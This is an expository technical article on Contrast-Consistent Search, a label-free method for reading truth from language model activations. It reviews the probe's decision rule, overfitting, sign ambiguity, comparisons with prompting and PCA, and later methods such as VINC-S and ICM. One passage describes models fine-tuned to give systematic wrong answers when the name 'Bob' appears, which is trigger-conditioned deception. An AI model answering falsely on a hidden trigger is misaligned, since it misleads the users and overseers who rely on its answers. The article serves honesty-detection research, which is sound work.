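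A trained probe provides two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes". One is p⁺, and the other is 1 − p⁻. They would be equal if the probe were perfectly consistent, but the consistency loss only discourages differences. Burns and colleagues therefore take the average:

p̃ = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

The answer is "yes" if p̃ is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. This assumes that a high probability means "true", which the training does not guarantee.

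Suppose the probe gives p⁺ = 0.95 and p⁻ = 0.60. Taken literally, these values mean that "yes" and "no" are both probably true. The consistency loss is 0.55² = 0.3025 and the confidence loss is 0.60² = 0.36, for a total of about 0.66, more than three times the loss of the best fixed guess. But the average is ½ (0.95 + 0.40) = 0.675, so the answer is "yes". If "yes" is correct, the pair counts as a success despite its high loss.

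Fry and colleagues show that the rule reduces to something much simpler:

1. The average is above 0.5 when p⁺ + 1 − p⁻ is above 1, which means that p⁺ > p⁻.
2. The sigmoid always rises as its input rises, so p⁺ > p⁻ exactly when θ·φ̃(x⁺) + b > θ·φ̃(x⁻) + b.
3. The bias is the same on both sides, so it cancels. What remains is θ·(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0.

The expression in brackets is the difference vector, the normalized activation of the first answer minus that of the second. CCS projects it onto θ and answers "yes" if the result is positive. The size of the probabilities, their sum and the bias do not directly affect the answer.

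In the example, the inputs to the sigmoid are about 2.94 for the "yes" text and 0.41 for the "no" text. Lowering the bias by 1.67 makes them 1.27 and −1.27, which changes the probabilities to 0.78 and 0.22 and reduces the loss from 0.66 to 0.05. The answer is still "yes", because the difference between the inputs is still 2.54. The bias can affect the answer only by changing which θ the training finds. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* omits the bias.

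CCS needs only to rank the two texts within each pair, not to sort individual texts into true and false. Fry and colleagues plotted activations from T5-base, a small model, on the yes-no questions of BoolQ, and found that the line where the probe outputs 0.5 did not cleanly separate the true texts from the false ones. Someone checking a single statement would therefore do better to write out its opposite and compare the probe's outputs for the two than to rely on the output for the statement alone.

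Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop treating the probe's outputs as probabilities. They trained probes on the encoder and decoder of the small UnifiedQA model, using questions from BoolQ. The encoder probe gave more confident outputs but was right only 52% of the time. The decoder probe was right 98% of the time, although its outputs clustered around 0.5. Confidence therefore did not indicate which probe was more accurate. Burns and colleagues had listed calibrating the probabilities as a possible improvement.

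### Low loss in training, high loss on new questions

The CCS paper includes a histogram of p̃ for UnifiedQA on COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. If the probe is both consistent and confident, nearly all the values should lie near 0 or 1. The histogram shows the training questions, and the paper does not report the loss on test questions.

Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured that loss on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using ten random seeds per experiment and datasets where a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. On test questions, the loss was sometimes above 0.20, which is the loss from always answering 0.4. When Roger redrew the COPA histogram with test questions, a bump appeared around 0.5. The probe was often very confident that both texts in a pair were true, or that both were untrue. In either case, one of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is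 near 1 and the other is near 0, so their average is near 0.5.

The probes had overfitted to details of the training questions that did not carry over to new ones, but their accuracy on test questions was still high. Roger found that they usually scored the right answer higher than the wrong one, so comparing the two scores still gave the right result.

The earlier toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a probe with no bias gives a weight of 1 both to the truth axis (+1 or −1) and to the animal axis (+3 or −3). For two questions whose right answer is "yes", it gives these results:

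| Question | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Average p̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About an animal | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.52 | 0.55 |
| About something else | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The probe classifies both texts as true for the animal question and both as false for the other question. Its loss is far above 0.20 in both cases, and both averages are close to 0.5. It still answers both questions correctly, because the animal axis adds the same amount to both halves of a pair and so cancels out in the difference vector.

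Training would remove the animal axis from this probe, since the consistency loss penalizes it heavily. A probe trained on real activations can go wrong in many more ways. UnifiedQA's activations have 1,024 entries, while COPA's 300 training questions make only 600 texts in a single prompt wording. With fewer texts than entries, some direction usually gives a low loss for almost any balanced division of the training texts into "true" and "false". Such a direction can depend on shared features that happen to cancel out across the training questions but not elsewhere. Using several wordings makes this less likely, but the wordings repeat the same 300 questions.

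Roger recommends more training data or stronger regularization, meaning techniques such as weight decay that limit how closely a probe can fit its training data. The tests used AdamW's default weight decay of 0.01. Without it, the test loss was much worse and accuracy fell somewhat.

Burns agreed that the paper should have said that the histogram showed training data, and said the authors had already corrected this in the conference version. But Burns did not consider the distinction between training and test data essential, because CCS uses no labels and so people can train it on the very questions they want answered. Burns described CCS as a way of sorting texts into two groups, and cared more about whether the groups were accurate than about the loss. Another commenter objected that papers on unsupervised learning usually have a test set too, and that the gap Roger found might show why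 they need one.

Burns's reply works as a defence of the accuracy figures, since those come from test questions. It is less convincing for the method's intended use, where nobody knows the answers. Accuracy can't be measured there, and the loss is one of the few signals left. Burns and colleagues use the loss to choose among the ten runs and between the encoder and the decoder. If a probe can reach a low training loss by overfitting, that loss is weak evidence that the run is good. The loss on held-out questions would be a better check, and it also requires no labels. Even then, Roger's results show that a high loss would not prove the answers wrong.

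### Which side is "true"

CCS can divide the answers perfectly into true and false groups without identifying which group is true. Changing the sign of θ and the bias turns each probability p into 1 − p, so a pair with probabilities (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The total loss is zero in both cases, so a probe that detects falsehood is as good a solution as one that detects truth.

Reversing a pair that isn't perfectly consistent can slightly change the original loss. For example, reversing (0.9, 0.2) gives (0.1, 0.8) and lowers the loss from 0.05 to 0.02. This happens because the loss favors low probabilities, regardless of which answer is right. With Farquhar and colleagues' symmetric loss, both pairs have a loss of 0.02. The random start therefore determines which way round the probe ends up, as *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* notes. That paper adds a pretraining step to break the symmetry,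 so that its method needs few labels or none.

Burns and colleagues deal with the problem by scoring each test set both ways and reporting the higher accuracy. If the probe's answers are right 20% of the time, they reverse all of them and report 80%. This uses one bit of information from the labels to choose between the two readings.

One bit is very little compared with the hundreds of labels a supervised probe needs, but using it to choose the better reading means that no score can fall below 50%. If a probe guessed at random on 400 questions, this choice would raise its average score to about 52%. The effect is greater for a probe with a random direction, because its errors are not independent. A random direction might agree with the truth 70% of the time or disagree 70% of the time, and both would score 70%. Roger gives this as the reason untrained probes can score above 50%.

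The choice of which side counts as "true" is also made separately for each test set. A probe trained on film reviews could be right on 80% of new film reviews and 30% of news questions, and its scores would be 80% and 70%, because its answers to the news questions would be swapped. High accuracy on a new task therefore shows that the probe separates true answers from false ones there, but not that "true" is on the same side as before.

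A few questions with known answers would usually be enough to decide which side of the probe means "true". If the probe groups 80% of questions correctly, a single known question identifies the right side 80% of the time, and a majority vote over 11 independent questions does so about 99% of the time. EleutherAI, a research group, uses training labels to choose the sign for a related method based on principal components, so it doesn't need the test labels. For questions that nobody can answer, however, this approach requires assuming that the side that means "true" on easy questions also means "true" on hard ones.

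### Finding the true side with "and" and "or"

Burns and colleagues also describe a way to choose the side with no labels at all. They did not test it. Suppose CCS puts "Cats are mammals" in group A and "Sharks are mammals" in group B. If the grouping is right, one statement is true and the other false, though the probe's output doesn't show which is which. Joining them gives two new statements whose truth is certain:

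- "Cats are mammals and sharks are mammals" must be false, because one part is false.
- "Cats are mammals or sharks are mammals" must be true, because one part is true.

If the probe puts the "and" sentence in group B and the "or" sentence in group A, then group A is the true one.

This works because swapping "true" and "false" everywhere breaks the rule for "and" but not the rule for negation. A statement and its negation would still have opposite values, so contrast pairs alone cannot reveal the swap. But a true statement joined to a false one with "and" is false, and the swap would label the result "true" even though one of its parts is labelled "false".

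The proposal depends on the model computing whether a compound sentence is true and representing the result along the same direction as for simple sentences. The batch would also need to contain more than one kind of compound sentence. If every sentence joins a true statement to a false one with "and", they are all false. Subtracting the averages during normalization would then remove truth along with the answer word, as in the earlier example where "yes" was always right.

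Burns suspected that the open models of the time were too bad at "and" and "or" for even a linear probe to accurately classify sentences that use them, but thought that someone should try. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) tried it in a workshop paper, *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, and reported that they had used the logic of "and" to make CCS fully unsupervised. The paper also examined why CCS does poorly on models such as GPT-J.

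A later experiment, *CCS on compound sentences*, tested larger models, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. It took answers from TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and joined them in pairs. Half the resulting sentences were correct. These are the accuracies for Llama 3, with each CCS probe trained only on simple answers:

| Test sentences | CCS | Random probes | Supervised probe |
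|---|---|---|---|
| Simple answers | 76% | 65% | 98% |
| Joined with "and" | 75% | 57% | 97% |
| Joined with "or" | 61% | 55% | 97% |

The supervised probes, each trained on the type of sentence it was tested on, also reached about 97% with Llama 2. Burns's worry therefore does not apply to these models, because a probe trained with labels can easily read the truth of both kinds of compound sentence from their activations. CCS recovered much of this information for "and" but very little for "or". The experiment's author suspects that "or" is ambiguous, since it can mean "one or both" or "one but not both". But that ambiguity should not affect the sign test, because an "or" sentence that joins one true and one false statement is true on both readings.

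The random probes averaged 55 to 65% across the two models, but they should average 50% if their signs are random. This suggests that the experiment also scored each probe by the better of its two readings. If so, the 75% accuracy on "and" sentences doesn't show that the probe put true "and" sentences on the same side as true simple ones. The proposal to choose a side by majority vote requires this, even though 75% seems accurate enough for the vote.

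Burns also suggests adding a loss for "and" to the training, [p(A and B) − p(A) × p(B)]², but did not test it. If A is true and B is false, a perfect probe gives 1 and 0 for the parts and 0 for the whole, so this loss is 0. The reversed probe gives 0 and 1 for the parts and 1 for the whole, so its loss is 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has a loss of (0.5 − 0.25)² = 0.0625. The extra loss would therefore penalize both a reversed probe and an uninformative one, and Burns thought there was a reasonable chance that rules for "and" and "or" could replace the confidence loss. For probabilities between 0 and 1, however, multiplying p(A) by p(B) is correct only if A and B are independent, and two answers to the same question rarely are.

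## Accuracy against zero-shot prompting

A label-free probe is of little use if simply asking the model gives the same answers. Burns and colleagues therefore compared CCS with zero-shot prompting on the same questions, in the same wordings. On average, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the better of two versions of zero-shot prompting. These averages cover five models with very different results, so the 4-point margin needs to be examined model by model.

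### The methods in the comparison

Zero-shot prompting picks the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. An answer such as "choice 1" can span several tokens, so Burns and colleagues average the log probability over its tokens.

Plain zero-shot prompting picks the first answer when the model's score for it, l₊, is higher than the score for the second, l₋. But models often favor one answer word regardless of the question. To correct for this, calibrated zero-shot prompting picks the first answer when l₊ > l₋ + γ, where the researchers set the threshold γ so that the method picks each answer half the time.

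Suppose l₊ − l₋ is 3.0, 2.2, 1.1 and 0.4 for four film reviews, and only the first two reviews are positive. Plain zero-shot prompting uses a threshold of 0, so it labels all four positive and gets two right. Raising the threshold γ to any value between 1.1 and 2.2 splits the answers evenly and gets all four right, because both positive reviews already score higher than both negative ones.

Burns and colleagues train one CCS probe per dataset by default, but they also report a version that trains a single probe on all ten datasets together. The supervised ceiling comes from a logistic regression probe that takes the activations of both halves of a pair side by side, so it has about twice as many parameters as a CCS probe.

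RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoder-only models, which learn by filling in masked words and do not naturally continue a prompt with an answer. Burns and colleagues therefore fine-tuned both on MNLI, a labelled dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. They then used the probability of "entailment" minus the probability of "contradiction" as the model's score.

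CCS doesn't need this fine-tuning, but Burns and colleagues ran it on the same fine-tuned models as prompting to keep the comparison fair. Using these models makes prompting a strong baseline. It also means that labelled entailment data had already shaped the activations CCS searched in two of the five models. Two of the ten test datasets, RTE and QNLI, are close to the entailment task.

### Results for the six models

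Accuracies are percentages averaged over the ten datasets and all their wordings. The last column is CCS accuracy minus calibrated zero-shot accuracy.

| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | CCS, all datasets | Supervised ceiling | CCS margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 60.1 | 79.8 | −2.2 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 86.1 | +2.2 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 78.1 | +5.7 |
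| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 72.7 | 84.6 | +12.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 84.8 | 89.8 | +1.7 |
| T0 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 84.8 | 90.5 | −12.9 |
| Mean without T0 | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 83.7 | +4.0 |

Calibration alone raises the accuracy of zero-shot prompting by 4.4 points, and CCS adds another 4.0 points. CCS therefore beats plain zero-shot prompting by 8.4 points, but Burns and colleagues chose calibrated prompting, the harder baseline, for their comparison.

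Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. This made T0's outputs unusually good on these tasks, and calibrated zero-shot prompting with T0 did as well as the supervised ceiling. UnifiedQA had also been trained on one of the ten datasets, BoolQ, but Burns and colleagues did not expect this to matter much.

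Excluding T0 is reasonable when testing whether CCS beats prompting, but the T0 result is still useful for judging CCS. On T0's activations, a supervised linear probe was 90.5% accurate and CCS was only 77.6% accurate. The activations therefore represented the right answer linearly, but CCS often found something else. Training one CCS probe on all the datasets closed about half of the gap, though it made little difference on average for the other models.

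### Where the four points come from

The five margins total 20.1 points, of which T5 contributes 12.7, or 63%. Their median is 2.2 points, and the average of the other four is about 1.9. The average margin across all six models is 1.2 points.

CCS improves on zero-shot prompting most where prompting is least accurate. Its two largest gains are on T5 and GPT-J, which answer fewer than 60% of the questions correctly even after calibration. On models where calibrated prompting exceeds 75% accuracy, CCS adds about 2 points, except on T0, where it is 13 points less accurate.

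A comparison with UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned to answer questions, suggests a reason for the large margin on T5. UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy is 21.6 points higher than T5's, but its supervised ceiling is only 5.2 points higher. Much of what a probe can read from UnifiedQA was evidently readable in T5 too, but was poorly reflected in T5's outputs. CCS recovered some of that information, as it was intended to. But the margin may also be large because T5 had not learned to respond to this kind of prompt, in which case better prompting or light fine-tuning could recover the same information.

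### Sensitivity to wording

Burns and colleagues also measured how much accuracy depends on the wording of the prompt. For each model and dataset, they took the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings, then averaged over datasets. Over the five models, the average standard deviation was 6.9 points for plain zero-shot prompting, 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot prompting, 3.2 for CCS and 2.4 for the supervised ceiling.

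CCS reduced the spread in accuracy across wordings more consistently than it raised accuracy. The standard deviation fell for five models, with the largest drop for UnifiedQA (from 7.1 to 2.7 points) and the smallest for RoBERTa (from 6.2 to 4.1). It rose only for T0, from 2.7 to 3.3. If accuracies follow a bell curve, about two thirds of wordings score between 61 and 73% with calibrated prompting and between 68 and 74% with CCS. Choosing a wording without being able to check it is therefore less risky with CCS.

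CCS would have much less of an advantage over zero-shot prompting if someone could pick the best wording for each method. If accuracy across wordings follows a bell curve, the best of nine should score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or roughly 76% for both methods. This suggests that CCS's advantage comes more from doing better on bad wordings than from doing better on the best ones. Picking the best wording requires labels, so it isn't an option for questions nobody can answer.

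Part of the stability comes from using one CCS probe for every wording of a dataset, which requires a direction that works for all of them, whereas prompting handles each wording separately. Adding still more variety had mixed effects. When Burns and colleagues trained one probe on all ten datasets, the spread for T5 doubled from 3.0 to 6.0 points, making it almost the same as the spread for calibrated prompting.

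A small spread can also go with poor accuracy. CCS varies least on GPT-J, by 2.5 points, but its accuracy there is only 61.7%. Its scores on that model are close to 50%, and reversing any result below 50% narrows the spread further.

### What the significance test covers

Burns and colleagues report that the difference between 71.2% and 67.2% is statistically significant at the 0.00001 level, based on the 3,800 test questions. The standard error of an accuracy measured on n independent questions is at most 1/(2√n), or about 0.8 percentage points for 3,800 questions. They don't count the several wordings of each question or the several models it goes to, so this upper bound is cautious.

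A gap of 4 points is about five standard errors. The test they use, a Wald test, squares this ratio and compares it with a chi-squared distribution. (The formula in the paper omits the square on the difference, but the corrected version gives a value of about 24 and a probability below one in a million, so the conclusion stands.)

The test treats zero-shot accuracy as a fixed number, though it comes from the same limited sample. If the two accuracies had independent errors of 0.8 points each, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the probability of a gap this large by chance would be about 1 in 2,000. Because both methods answer the same questions, their errors are probably positively correlated, which would likely make that probability even smaller. Either way, CCS would very probably still be ahead on these five models if new questions were drawn from the same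 ten datasets.

Testing more questions would not show whether CCS also beats zero-shot prompting on other models. Its margins over prompting on the five models range from −2.2 to +12.7 points, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The models are not a random sample, and they aren't fully independent, since UnifiedQA derives from T5. If they were a random sample, the average margin would have a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +11. The datasets aren't a random or fully independent sample either, since two are sets of reviews and two ask for the topic of a text. Results this uneven are much stronger evidence that CCS beat prompting on this collection of models and datasets than that it beats prompting in general.

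### How even the comparison is

CCS and calibrated zero-shot prompting both benefit from the balanced datasets. Calibration makes half the predictions "yes" and half "no", which is right only if the correct answers are split evenly. If "yes" were correct for 75% of the questions, calibrated prompting would get at least 25% of the questions wrong. An imbalance would also weaken the signal that CCS relies on.

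The evaluation chooses the CCS probe's sign from the test labels, which gives CCS an advantage over prompting because its accuracy can't fall below 50%. This matters little for a probe that is right 90% of the time, but it raises the average where CCS has found nothing useful. A stricter comparison would choose the sign using other questions, or also reverse prompting's answers when that raises accuracy. The second option would help prompting most on T5 and GPT-J, where its calibrated accuracy is closest to 50% and may well fall below that on some datasets or wordings.

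In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger tested how much this scoring rule can raise a probe's accuracy by applying it to untrained CCS probes, which kept their random starting directions. On some easy datasets, these probes averaged 75% accuracy. CCS did better, but Roger concluded that future work should compare it with random probes rather than with random guessing.

Burns agreed that this was a good point but disputed that the gap was small. Where random probes did best, they reached 75% accuracy and CCS reached 95%, with a fifth as many errors. Burns also doubted that random directions would do so well on most models and datasets. Roger had tested only two models, on datasets where supervised probes did well, so the 75% is not an estimate for the whole original comparison.

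The zero-shot baseline could also have been stronger. Burns and colleagues did not look for instructions or examples that would improve it, and it seems GPT-J could have scored higher. When they added a prefix of absurd wrong answers to the prompts, intending to mislead the models, GPT-J's calibrated zero-shot accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.2%. CCS scored 61.2% with the same prefix, so its lead on GPT-J shrank from 5.7 points to 2.0.

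### Whether the gain is too small to matter

CCS's accuracy of 71.2% is arguably poor, given that guessing gives about 50%. It still gets 29% of the questions wrong, which makes it unsuitable for any decision where a wrong answer would have serious consequences. Calibrated prompting scores 67.2%, so CCS removes about one error in eight and closes only a quarter of the gap to the supervised ceiling.

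Burns and colleagues say in the paper that outperforming methods based on model outputs "wasn't our main goal". They wanted to show that unlabelled activations are enough to classify answers accurately. Burns later described CCS as "more of a prototype than something ready for practice".

For that aim, the more relevant comparison is with guessing, at 50% accuracy, and the supervised ceiling, at 83.7%. CCS closes 63% of the gap between them without using labels in training, including 81% for UnifiedQA and 42% for GPT-J. These figures slightly overstate its performance, because the choice of sign raises its real floor somewhat above 50%, but they show why the result surprised people in 2022. However, if beating prompting was never the point, the 4-point margin is a weak argument for using CCS where a model's outputs are available and honest. The case for CCS then depends on situations where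 the outputs are unreliable.

### GPT-J and other autoregressive models

An autoregressive model generates text by predicting each token from the ones before it. GPT-J was the only purely autoregressive model among the six, and CCS had its lowest accuracy on it, 61.7%. The supervised ceiling for GPT-J was 78.1%, so a lack of readable information doesn't explain the low accuracy. This matters for the method's prospects because the well-known chatbots are also autoregressive.

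Part of the trouble is that the probe by default reads the last layer at the last token of the answer. Roger added a distracting suffix after the answer and found that CCS on GPT-J then depended heavily on which tokens came last when it used the final layers, and much less when it used earlier ones. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer of such a model only needs to hold information that helps predict the next token, and whether the answer was true may no longer help once other words follow it.

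Roger acknowledges that this account is incomplete, because a supervised probe still worked well on the last layer with the suffix in place. The information was still there, but CCS could no longer find it. Truth may have become a minor source of variation compared with whatever the suffix introduced, which would hurt a search without labels far more than one with them. Roger advised using intermediate layers. Without a suffix, doing so on GPT-J gave only a very small gain in the original paper's tests, so the choice of layer does not explain the weak headline figure.

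Bashkansky and colleagues tried to improve the method itself. They report better results on autoregressive models after replicating work by Nora Belrose and Alex Mallen, and they also studied prompts that include several examples. They added an "early exit" baseline, which applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer instead of the last. This is a useful control because if an early exit does as well as CCS, the gain over prompting comes from reading an earlier layer, and the search for a consistent direction adds nothing.

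EleutherAI found that CCS varied a good deal between runs, datasets and models, so getting a good probe could take many attempts. In spring 2023, researchers at EleutherAI and elsewhere developed an alternative called VINC-S. It finds a direction along which activations vary a lot, the two halves of a contrast pair vary in opposite ways, and paraphrases of a statement get similar scores. It can also use some labels. VINC-S computes the direction in a single matrix calculation, so the result doesn't depend on a random start.

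The team tested VINC-S on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer truthfully when it contained "Alice". They trained the probes on easy questions with Alice and tested how well they ranked answers to harder questions with Bob. With the best settings, VINC-S scored 0.648 averaged over all layers, where 0.5 is chance. A direction computed from labelled averages scored 0.63, and a simpler label-free method scored 0.611. The team called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

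Later results show that autoregressive models do not defeat CCS as such. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* tested it on nine datasets with Llama 2 7B. These are the average accuracies at the answer token:

| Dataset | CCS accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% |
| Locations of cities | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% |
| IMDB reviews | 87% |
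| EntailmentBank | 79% |
| SNLI | 71% |
| COPA | 59% |
| RTE | 54% |

Within a single model and layer, CCS's accuracy across datasets ranges from perfect to barely better than guessing. An average therefore depends greatly on which datasets it includes. GPT-J's average of 61.7% is partly due to its ten datasets including COPA, RTE and other tasks that require inference. The Llama 2 experiment had no prompting baseline, so it can't show whether CCS beat the model's own answers on any of the tasks it tested.

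### Comparisons on newer models

In 2025, Burns and other researchers tested CCS on Llama 3.1 models as a baseline for a newer label-free method. That method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It uses the model's own predictions to label a whole dataset:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and let the model predict its label, with the examples labelled so far in the prompt.
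3. Repair contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that both carry the label "true".
4. Keep the new label if it improves the overall score. If it does not, sometimes keep it anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

The score is α·P − I. P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts the contradictions, and α sets the weight of P relative to I. After the search, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

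The three tasks are to judge whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct (GSM8K), whether an answer to a question is true (TruthfulQA), and which of two replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The last column gives the accuracy after fine-tuning on correct labels or, for Alpaca, on labels from human annotators.

| Benchmark | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
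| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The CCS figures are for the best layer and the better of the two signs, yet CCS still does little better than guessing on Alpaca. The TruthfulQA figure depends on the set-up, since the experiment with compound sentences gave 76% for simple TruthfulQA answers with Llama 3 70B. The ICM and CCS results aren't fully comparable, because fine-tuning can change the whole model, while CCS trains only a linear probe.

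Even with a highly optimized prompt, zero-shot prompting was often no more accurate than random guessing on the same benchmarks. CCS therefore probably still has an advantage over prompting an untuned model on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes CCS as "moderately outperforming" zero-shot prompting and falling well short of supervised methods, but this description comes from its review of earlier work, not from these tests.

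CCS may beat zero-shot prompting without finding anything that better use of the model's outputs would miss. ICM uses only those outputs, which CCS was designed to avoid, and comes within about 1 point of training on the correct labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA. If its search starts with no labelled examples, ICM reduces to zero-shot prompting and performs almost at random. The researchers attribute this to the model lacking the context to interpret the task. A low zero-shot score can therefore result from an unclear task as well as from outputs that don't reflect information in the model.

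In 2026, Canavan and colleagues compared bootstrapped few-shot prompting, a method of this kind that needs less compute, with CCS and zero-shot prompting on Llama 3.1. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, those labels go into the prompt for the next round, and the process repeats. Earlier work had found the resulting labels about as accurate as ICM's. Canavan and colleagues tested the methods mostly under conditions meant to make label-free methods fail, and no method worked reliably.

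One of their tasks was to rank malicious sequences of computer commands above safe ones by suspiciousness. They scored the ranking, with 0.5 as chance, so a badly placed threshold could not lower prompting's score. With a balanced training set and the 8-billion-parameter model, CCS scored about 0.75. Zero-shot prompting does not depend on the training set, and it apparently scored no higher than 0.75, since the only method they report above that level in the unbalanced tests was a probe trained with labels on an easier task. CCS therefore at least matched zero-shot prompting here without an advantage from calibration. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, CCS did not exceed 0.75 either, and real collections of commands are likely to be closer to that balance than to an even split.

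## Why simpler methods do almost as well

CCS picks one of the countless directions in activation space without using labels. Burns and colleagues argue that it succeeds because truth is a salient feature, meaning that the activations vary a lot along it. Their evidence is that two simpler methods find directions nearly as accurate as those from CCS, and that CCS often needs very little data.

### Two methods without the CCS loss

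Both methods start from the difference vectors. The two texts in a pair are almost identical except that one is true and the other false, so these vectors should mostly reflect truth.

The first method uses principal component analysis (PCA), which lists perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. The method projects each difference vector onto the top component and sorts the questions by the sign of the result. In the simplest toy model from earlier, the difference vector is (0, 2) when "yes" is right and (0, −2) when "no" is right. All the variation is along axis 2, so the top component is the truth direction.

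Burns and colleagues point out a weakness in this method. A network could shrink the values along one direction tenfold and enlarge them again in the next layer. Its behaviour would stay the same, but the top component could change. Their second method, bimodal salience search, therefore ignores scale. It looks for a direction along which the difference vectors form two separate humps, one on each side of zero. Writing c for a difference vector, it minimizes this loss:

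L(θ) = [var(θ·c where θ·c < 0) + var(θ·c where θ·c ≥ 0)] / var(θ·c)

The numerator measures the spread within each hump, and the denominator measures the overall spread. Suppose four difference vectors project to −1.2, −0.8, 0.8 and 1.2. The variance is 0.04 on each side of zero and 1.04 overall, so the loss is (0.04 + 0.04)/1.04, or about 0.08. A single bell curve centred on zero has a loss of about 0.73. Multiplying every projection by ten multiplies every variance by 100, so the loss stays the same. The search starts from 20 random directions and keeps the result with the lowest loss.

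These are the average accuracies over all ten datasets, in percent:

| Model | CCS | Top principal component | Two-humped direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 59.9 | 60.7 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 78.3 | 79.3 |
| T0 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 76.7 |
| Mean without T0 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 69.8 |

An appendix to the same paper gives slightly higher averages for the same setting, 70.1% for the top component and 70.2% for the two-humped direction. CCS therefore leads by 1 to 2 points. The standard error of each average is up to 0.8 points, so chance could account for much of the lead. All three methods beat calibrated zero-shot prompting, which scores 67.2%.

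The simpler methods reach 97 to 99% of CCS's accuracy. Because guessing already gets 50%, a fairer measure is the gain over guessing, and on that they reach 91 to 95% of CCS's gain. Their accuracy also varies more with the wording of the prompt. In the main comparison, the standard deviation across wordings is 4.7 points for the top component and 4.3 for the two-humped direction, compared with 3.2 for CCS. On T0, the top component is 19 points less accurate than CCS and varies by 13 points across wordings, so the average without T0 omits its worst result.

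### Training on a few pairs

To find out how much data CCS needs, Burns and colleagues trained it on 1, 2, 4 and larger numbers of unlabelled pairs in a single wording, then tested it on all the wordings. They drew 32 random samples of each size and averaged the results.

CCS did better with more contrast pairs, but it often did well with few, and on some datasets with only one. Results from a single pair varied greatly between datasets. Burns and colleagues conclude that the direction may be relatively easy to find.

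The test was somewhat generous because it used the wording with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each model and dataset, and finding that wording requires labels. It also matters which pairs supplied the averages subtracted during normalization. If they came from a larger batch, the probe trained on one pair but the method used more. If they came from the single pair, normalization left only zeros, so the probe had nothing to learn from and stayed close to its random start. An untrained probe is therefore the natural comparison.

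### Why untrained probes beat 50%

The untrained probes in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* averaged about 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Choosing the better of the two ways to read a probe's output raises the accuracy of random guessing by only about 2 points, so it doesn't explain most of the 25-point gain over chance.

A random direction is almost never perpendicular to the truth direction, so it picks up some of the truth signal along with other variation. Its accuracy depends on how large the signal is compared with that variation. Suppose truth accounts for a share s of the variance of the difference vectors, and the rest is spread over many other directions. If we choose the better of its two readings, a random direction's average accuracy is about ½ + arctan(r)/π, where r = √(s/(1 − s)).

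| Share of variance due to truth | Average accuracy of a random direction |
|---|---|
| 1% | 53% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 75% |

In this simplified model, 75% accuracy means that truth accounts for half the variation between the two statements in each pair. Random probes do well because pairing the statements has already removed most of the other variation that would obscure truth.

Burns similarly replied to Roger that the result was a bit of additional evidence that accurate directions can be quite salient. CCS still made only a fifth as many errors as random probes where those probes did best, so training finds a much better direction.

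Later results support Burns's doubt that random probes would do this well in general. Fry and colleagues tested random probes on five datasets, using DeBERTa, GPT-Neo, and the encoder and decoder of a small UnifiedQA model. With DeBERTa, random probes averaged 81% on each of the two review datasets. Across all models and datasets, they averaged 64%, compared with 71% for CCS. With GPT-Neo, they averaged 56% and CCS averaged 55%, so comparing CCS only with guessing would have wrongly attributed its gain to training.

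### The pairs matter more than the loss

Replacing the CCS loss with PCA lowers accuracy by only a point or two, so most of the performance must come from the normalized contrast pairs, which both methods use. Explanations of CCS nevertheless tend to emphasize the logical rule behind its loss.

Subtracting one half of each contrast pair from the other removes much of the irrelevant variation before any search begins. Film reviews differ in length, style, subject and many other ways, and PCA on the activations of single reviews would probably find one of those differences. The subtraction cancels whatever the two halves share, leaving far fewer features for a search to confuse with truth.

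Fry and colleagues reached the same conclusion after testing several objectives of their own. More than one loss gave high accuracy, and they credit CCS's success to its training data, which make the difference between the two halves of each contrast pair visible. EleutherAI reports that good performance often required scoring this difference instead of a single text.

All three methods answer by checking whether a projected difference vector is above or below zero. Only CCS has a bias, and it cancels out of the answers, as shown earlier. The remaining gap can therefore come only from the different directions the methods choose.

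### PCA also rewards consistency

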